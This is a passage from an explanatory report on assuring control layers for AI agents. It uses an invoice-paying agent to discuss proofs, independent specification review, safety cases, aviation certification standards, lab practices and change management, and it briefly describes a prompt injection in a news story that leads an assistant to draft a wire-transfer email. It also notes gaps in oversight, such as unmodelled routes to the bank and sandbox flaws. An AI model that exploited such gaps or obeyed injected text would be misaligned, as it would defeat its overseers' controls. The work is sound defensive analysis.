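A proof compares a program with a specification, so it can detect a mistake only if the two disagree. Suppose the company is in Sydney and a model takes "per day" to mean a UTC day. If the same model writes the code, the specification and the tests, all three will probably use UTC. The proof then succeeds, even though the agent can pay 1,000 before the limit resets during Sydney's working day and another 1,000 after.

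Having a separate author write the specification helps only if that author makes different mistakes. The proof then fails wherever the two authors read a rule differently, and someone can ask which reading is right.

Moon and Varshney's pipeline limits what Opus 4.7 can see when it writes the safety property, but the same model also writes the proof and the deliberate mistakes that test the proof, so a misunderstanding could affect all three. Using a model from another company may not help much. In the handover experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, it brought no significant improvement over using a different model from the same company. SIGOPS reports that models from several companies fell back on the same textbook patterns, perhaps because they learned TLA+ from the same published examples. Language models are also unreliable reviewers. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications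 in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, in which model judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

An independent check therefore needs information that doesn't come from the model. For a description of an existing program, recorded runs can provide it, as they did when they exposed the mismatch in the ZooKeeper specification that kept outdated votes. AWS's comparison of its new authorisation engine with the old one worked in the same way. For a new rule, the evidence has to come from the people who want the rule. If the finance department marks a trace with 2,000 paid between nine and five as forbidden, that reveals the time zone error, no matter how many models had agreed on UTC. The reviewers should give their answers before they see the specification's, because a confident explanation from a model could easily persuade them that they had meant what it said.

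### Is specification a missing discipline?

Most companies that deploy agents have no established procedure for this kind of review. In *The Missing Layer* (July 2026), Kumar and Jha argue that the problem is general. They divide AI oversight into five layers: making behaviour visible, specifying what is wanted, controlling actions, evaluating results and escalating problems to people. They argue that the specification layer lacks the shared vocabulary, design principles, governance and standards for combining work from different teams that mature engineering fields have. In many deployments, the specification is a system prompt that individual engineers edit as they see fit.

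They propose six principles. People who know the domain should be able to write specifications, and specifications from independent teams should combine without contradiction. A term should mean the same thing in every system. Whoever writes a specification should assume that the agent or an outsider will try to break the rules. Every decision should be traceable to a clause and version, and every change should have an owner and a process.

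The charge about vocabulary is fair. Moon and Varshney's "effect exclusivity", for example, is what security engineers have long called complete mediation. But the essay's table goes too far in listing "none" for all four indicators. Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor are design principles, and contracts with assumptions and guarantees are a way to combine components. Kumar and Jha also credit Cedar with formal semantics, a way to combine policies and versioned governance. They say that their diagnosis fails if existing work already meets the four indicators. Cedar comes close to meeting them for access rules, and OpenShell has since adopted it for agents. Their case is stronger for rules about what an agent may say or recommend, but it rests only on the systems they considered, since they left a structured survey for later.

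The essay's opening example also makes the missing work look too easy. A hidden instruction in a news story leads an assistant to draft an email telling a client to wire money. Kumar and Jha propose a two-line rule, which they say a monitor could enforce, that news may inform a summary but may not produce recommendations to act. But a person or program must still judge whether a sentence is a recommendation and whether it came from the news story. Schneider showed that a monitor that observes only one run can't in general enforce rules about the flow of information. It could enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on payment details in any draft based on outside news, if software can recognise payment details reliably.

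None of the six principles requires a specification to be right. The vacuous rule about a layer that is halted and awaiting approval could have an owner, a version number and a clear vocabulary, and no adversary could break it. A few test traces would improve one of the essay's own examples, a travel-booking specification. It limits the charges "in session" to the user's budget for that session but leaves unclear whether a new session brings a new budget. One line requires the user's confirmation to charge a payment, while a later rule requires it only above a threshold, so it isn't clear whether small charges need confirmation.

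Kumar and Jha want a failure to be traceable to a clause that somebody can revise, but they don't claim that their principles would eliminate such errors. Their prototype, CARMA, is meant to make failures traceable in this way for agents that load data into warehouses, but they haven't validated it yet. Their clinical example names a committee that owns the specification and two officials who must approve any change. In the invoice system, the finance department could own the limit and the list of forbidden traces. Engineers and their AI tools could propose changes to either but not make them.

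## What evidence is enough to put a control layer into service?

Suppose the finance department has approved the invoice rules and a proof shows that the layer's code follows them. Somebody still has to decide whether the agent may use the company's real account. The proof is only part of the evidence needed for that decision, because the company can also lose money through bank fees, a careless approver or payments that bypass the layer.

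### Claims, arguments and doubts

In aviation and nuclear power, developers often support the decision to put a system into service with a safety case. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* defines this as a report that explains, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use. The case applies only to that use, so a case for paying suppliers in one currency doesn't cover foreign transfers.

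A reviewer can doubt the claim, the evidence or the argument that connects them. For example, a developer might claim that no payment leaves more than one second after a stop order, and cite 3,000 successful drills as evidence. A payment that left after four seconds would refute the claim. If the clocks were out of sync, the drills didn't measure the true delay. If the drills all ran at night, their results could be correct but wouldn't support a claim about busy afternoons. A good safety case includes such doubts and the answers to them.

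The overall claim in a small case for the invoice agent is that at most 1,000 leaves the account in a day, payments stop on command, and payments over 50 go only to suppliers who are owed the money.

| Claim | Main evidence | Rests on | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer orders at most 1,000 in a day | An inductive invariant and a refinement proof for the code | Proof | The specification resets the total at the wrong hour |
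| The agent can reach the bank only through the layer | A solver's check of the network settings; attacks by outside testers, as in HACMS | Proof and tests | A flaw in the operating system lets the agent out |
| The bank carries out each order once and charges no fees | The bank's terms; a daily comparison of statements with the layer's log | Judgement and tests | The bank changes its terms |
| No payment leaves more than one second after a stop order | 3,000 drills without a failure, which support a failure rate below 0.1% | Tests | The drills ran under light load |
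| Approvers reject false invoices | A trial with planted forgeries | Tests and judgement | A swindler writes better forgeries than the staff did |
| These five claims cover every serious hazard | A review by finance and security staff | Judgement | Somebody names a hazard that isn't on the list |

The overall claim holds only if all six claims in the table are true. Suppose reviewers judge their probabilities, in order, to be 0.999, 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.90 and 0.90. By the rule used for contracts with probabilities, the chance that all six are true is at least the sum of these figures minus 5, which is 0.739. Raising the first figure, for the proof, to 1 would increase this bound only to 0.740, while raising the approvers' figure from 0.90 to 0.95 would increase it to 0.789. These numbers are invented, and real ones would also be judgements, but the example shows why a team that has finished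 its proof should work on the other claims next.

### Resolute: an argument that breaks when the design changes

A safety case written as an ordinary document goes out of date as soon as somebody changes the design. Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2014), in *Resolute*, describe a tool that prevents this by building the argument from an architecture model in AADL. The user writes claims and rules for justifying them. For example, either of these rules is enough to show that other programs can't alter the memory of process *p*:

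memory_protected(p) ⇐ the operating system of p is seL4

memory_protected(p) ⇐ every process that shares p's memory is memory-safe

The tool looks up the facts in the model and searches for a proof. If it finds one, it displays the proof as a tree of claims, each supported by the claims below it. If it doesn't, it marks the claims that failed, and the user can click through to the part of the model that caused the failure.

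The team used Resolute on a drone in the HACMS programme. One argument was that, apart from sensor data, the motor controller receives only messages that have passed through a component called Decrypt. The argument succeeded on the first model. With the same rules, it failed on another version in which a safety controller could send messages that bypassed Decrypt.

A rule for the invoice system could be

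only_layer_pays ⇐ ∀c: destination(c) = bank ⇒ source(c) = control layer

where *c* ranges over the connections in the model. If a developer gives a new refund tool its own connection to the bank, the next run marks the claim as failed. But the claim still passes if the agent gains a route that nobody has modelled, such as the bank's website.

The team kept most of the rules when it moved from a simplified drone model to the real one, which had seven times as many software components. The main exception was a rule that traced each message back to its source, which doesn't work if data can flow in a circle. The new rule finds every component that data can reach before passing through Decrypt and checks that none of them has access to the motor controller.

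Resolute can't check whether the rules make sense. A user could write a rule that any component with a name is safe, and every argument would succeed. Gacek and colleagues therefore leave it to experts to decide whether a case is acceptable. Their version also had no specific place for assumptions, so the assumption that the bank charges no fees would have had to go into a text note.

### What aviation asks for

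Aviation has the most developed rules on evidence for software. Its standard DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C, sets requirements according to the harm a failure could cause, from level A (a catastrophic accident) down to level E. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains that its central demand is traceability in both directions. At level A, developers must trace every system requirement through more detailed requirements to source code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. In the invoice layer, developers would trace the approval rule to the code that holds payments and to tests at 50 and 51. If the layer contained a shortcut for urgent payments that no requirement covered, the reviewers would object even if it worked correctly.

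A supplement called DO-333 lets developers replace some of the tests with proofs, but doesn't oblige them to. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe what they must do instead. Developers who test normally measure which parts of the code their tests execute, to find missing tests, missing requirements and code that serves no requirement. A proof doesn't execute anything, so DO-333 substitutes four activities:

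| Activity | What developers must show | In the invoice layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | Every requirement has a proof, and every assumption has a justification | Why the team believes that the bank ignores repeated orders |
| Complete | The requirements define an output for every input condition, and the conditions for every output | The rules cover every amount from 1 to 1,000 without overlapping |
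| Dataflow | Outputs depend only on the intended inputs | The supplier's name doesn't affect the limit check |
| Extraneous | No code lacks a requirement | A person looks for leftovers such as the urgent-payment shortcut |

The completeness check can show that the rules handle every amount, but no formal method can detect every missing requirement. For example, the check would not reveal that the layer also needs a rule about bank fees.

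Airbus has used proofs in place of some tests for software on the A400M, A380 and A350. An engineer writes a contract for each function in the C code, then a tool tries to prove that the function meets it. The team must also check that the compiler preserves the proved properties. Higher-level requirements remain in ordinary language, so Airbus still tests the assembled software, including its timing. According to Moy and Ledinot, the method takes less effort overall than testing each function, especially when the code changes. Their co-authors work for Airbus and for makers of verification tools, so they have an interest in that conclusion. Dassault engineers checked a few hundred assertions about flight-control software. Automatic analysis of value ranges proved about 85% of them, and other proof tools handled the rest. This work didn't compare the cost of proof with that of testing, because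 people rather than tests had previously done the checking.

The slides *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) state that some testing always remains. They also require a formal model to be a conservative representation of the real thing, so it must not omit behaviour that matters to the property. The ZooKeeper model that treated two separate updates as one would fail this condition. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller apply three kinds of formal analysis to one flight guidance system to show what evidence each can supply.

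The proof tools need evidence too. NASA's *DO 330 case studies* examines obstacles to qualifying these tools under the companion standard DO-330 and investigates whether a tool could produce a certificate of each proof. A separate checker could then confirm the certificate, much as Lean's independent checkers check Lean proofs.

### Standards for learned components

These methods suit a control layer, which is conventional software, but they suit a neural network poorly because nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Test coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

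A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been working on the problem since 2019. Its standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, was still a draft in early December 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target date of 31 December 2026, six months later than the committee planned in 2025. It gives mid-2027 for documents with supporting information and worked examples. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on chips for neural networks, regulators are likely to recognise the standard as a means of complying with coming rules from EASA, the European aviation regulator.

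The committee's slides, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limit the first edition to networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and don't change afterwards, at level C or below. A later edition will cover reinforcement learning. Developers train leading language models partly by reinforcement learning, so an agent built on one would fall outside the first edition even if its control layer met DO-178C.

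| Document | Status in December 2026 | What the developer must specify |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | Performance, data quality and the development process |
| EASA's concept papers | Guidance since 2021; formal proposals since 2025 | Performance measures, data quality, and a bound on how much worse the network may do on new data |
| UL 4600, for autonomous products such as driverless cars | In force since 2020 | A safety case, with no fixed pass mark |
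| ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in road vehicles | In force since 2024 | Safety requirements for the AI component, with an argument that it meets them |

A requirement for a learned component is usually statistical. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) sets thresholds on measures of error, with confidence intervals, and checks them by bootstrapping. For example, engineers with 2,000 test flights might need to show with 95% confidence that the average error is at most 100 kg. They draw 2,000 flights at random from these, allowing repeats, and calculate the average error. They repeat this 10,000 times, and the network passes if at least 9,500 of the averages are 100 kg or less. Like the stop drills, this test covers only conditions similar to those in the data.

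Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, use such figures in the safety case. For a taxiing aircraft, they give the probability that it stays near the centre line and state the uncertainty in that probability. The aircraft could recalculate the probability as it moves and switch to a backup when confidence drops.

Regulators are starting with functions that can do little harm. EASA will not at first accept learned components at level A or B, and it makes no allowance for a network being only one part of a larger system. The US regulator, the FAA, has agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has reservations about ED-324 because the draft emphasises how developers build a network more than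 how well the finished network performs.

### AI laboratories and the law

Safety cases for the most capable AI models are at an earlier stage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about them nascent. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

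According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's training safety guidelines require a safety case that covers alignment training, the isolation of the model and live monitoring. Another team member looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior research and safety leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. If a new flaw might undermine the case, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run.

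The dissent report and the vetoes provide a formal way to raise doubts, which many safety cases lack. But all the reviewers with a veto work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. Auditors get enough access to check the case, but they have no veto in 卜's account. The account also mentions no formal specification or proof. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes layers of defence from sandboxes in research to monitoring after release.

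No leading laboratory appears to have published a formal specification and proof for a control layer it runs in production. Google DeepMind's Tether comes closest, with seven proved invariants for the policy in a research prototype. OpenAI has published a 35-second target for its Control Room but no formal model of it.

The law doesn't currently require proofs. The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, technical documentation, logs and human oversight. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An agent that pays suppliers is probably not high-risk under the Act. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework that relates its practices to the EU's code for general-purpose AI and to California's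 law on frontier models.

Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had made voluntary commitments to the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist. The standards could include a distinction that Zietsman finds in aviation guidance, between having evidence and having enough of it. An auditor could easily confirm that a company holds stop drills, but it is harder to decide whether 3,000 drills at night are enough, and a minimum standard would have to settle that.

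### Should anyone demand a proof?

The case against begins with aviation's record. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that, since the previous version of the standard appeared in 1992, nobody had died because software failed to implement its requirements. Developers achieved this mostly with tests and reviews, though verification could cost up to seven times as much as all other development. The record doesn't cover wrong requirements, as at Warsaw in 1993, where the braking software did what its designers had specified.

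That record is weaker evidence for an AI agent, because random tests do little to rule out a flaw that a swindler or an agent that keeps retrying is looking for. A proof covers every input in its model.

Cost used to be the main objection to requiring proofs, but it is a much weaker objection for small control layers now that AI can write the proofs. People still have to review the specification. Delay remains a problem where proofs break with every update, as they did at one stage in AWS's authorisation project.

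False confidence is more serious. A manager who hears that the payment layer is "formally verified" may not ask about fees or forged invoices. A legal duty to supply "a formal proof" could make this worse, because a company could satisfy it by proving only that its program always finishes. Any such duty should specify the property to be proved, such as the daily limit or the absence of other routes to the bank, and require the company to list the proof's assumptions.

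The evidence required should also depend on how much damage a failure could do. If the company keeps only 5,000 in the account that the layer uses, with no overdraft, a fault can't lose more than that before somebody refills it. Good tests and a daily check of the account statement may then be enough. No such cap exists for a layer that controls a power station or an AI with access to its own training code, so the demand for a proof is much easier to defend.

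### When something changes

Evidence applies only to the system examined, and agents change often. DO-330 has a useful rule for verification tools. According to Zietsman, developers may reuse a tool without requalifying it if nothing has changed. If only its environment has changed, they must show that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, they must requalify it, but analyzing the change can limit how much work they repeat. Developers bear the burden of proof in every case.

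The same approach works for the invoice agent:

| Change | Evidence that survives | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| A new language model | The proof of the limit, which allows for any agent | The attacks on the sandbox and the trial of approvers, since the new model may be more persuasive |
| A new tool for sending email | The proof of the limit | The hazard list and the check for other routes to the bank |
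| A daily limit of 5,000 | The structure of the proof, which the tool reruns with the new number | Finance's approval and the estimate of possible losses |
| A new connection to the bank | The invariant of the model | The match between code and model, the test for repeated orders and the stop drills |

Hosted language models can change without the customer doing anything, so the safety case should record which version was tested. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a similar rule at EASA, where a change to the computer that runs a network requires an impact analysis, and earlier approval doesn't automatically carry over. The US medical regulator lets manufacturers settle some changes in advance by submitting a plan that lists the changes they expect to make to an AI product and the performance limits beyond which they must apply again.

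Reviewing changes one at a time can miss a dangerous combination. Suppose the company restricts payments to a list of suppliers that only the finance department can edit. One team proposes to let the agent add suppliers to the list, which seems safe because a person still approves every payment over 50. Another team proposes to drop approval for suppliers on the list, which seems safe because only the finance department can edit it. If both changes go live in the same week, an agent that acts on a forged email can add a fraudulent supplier and pay out 1,000 a day without anyone's approval. The reviewers need to recheck the whole argument against the design with both changes in place.
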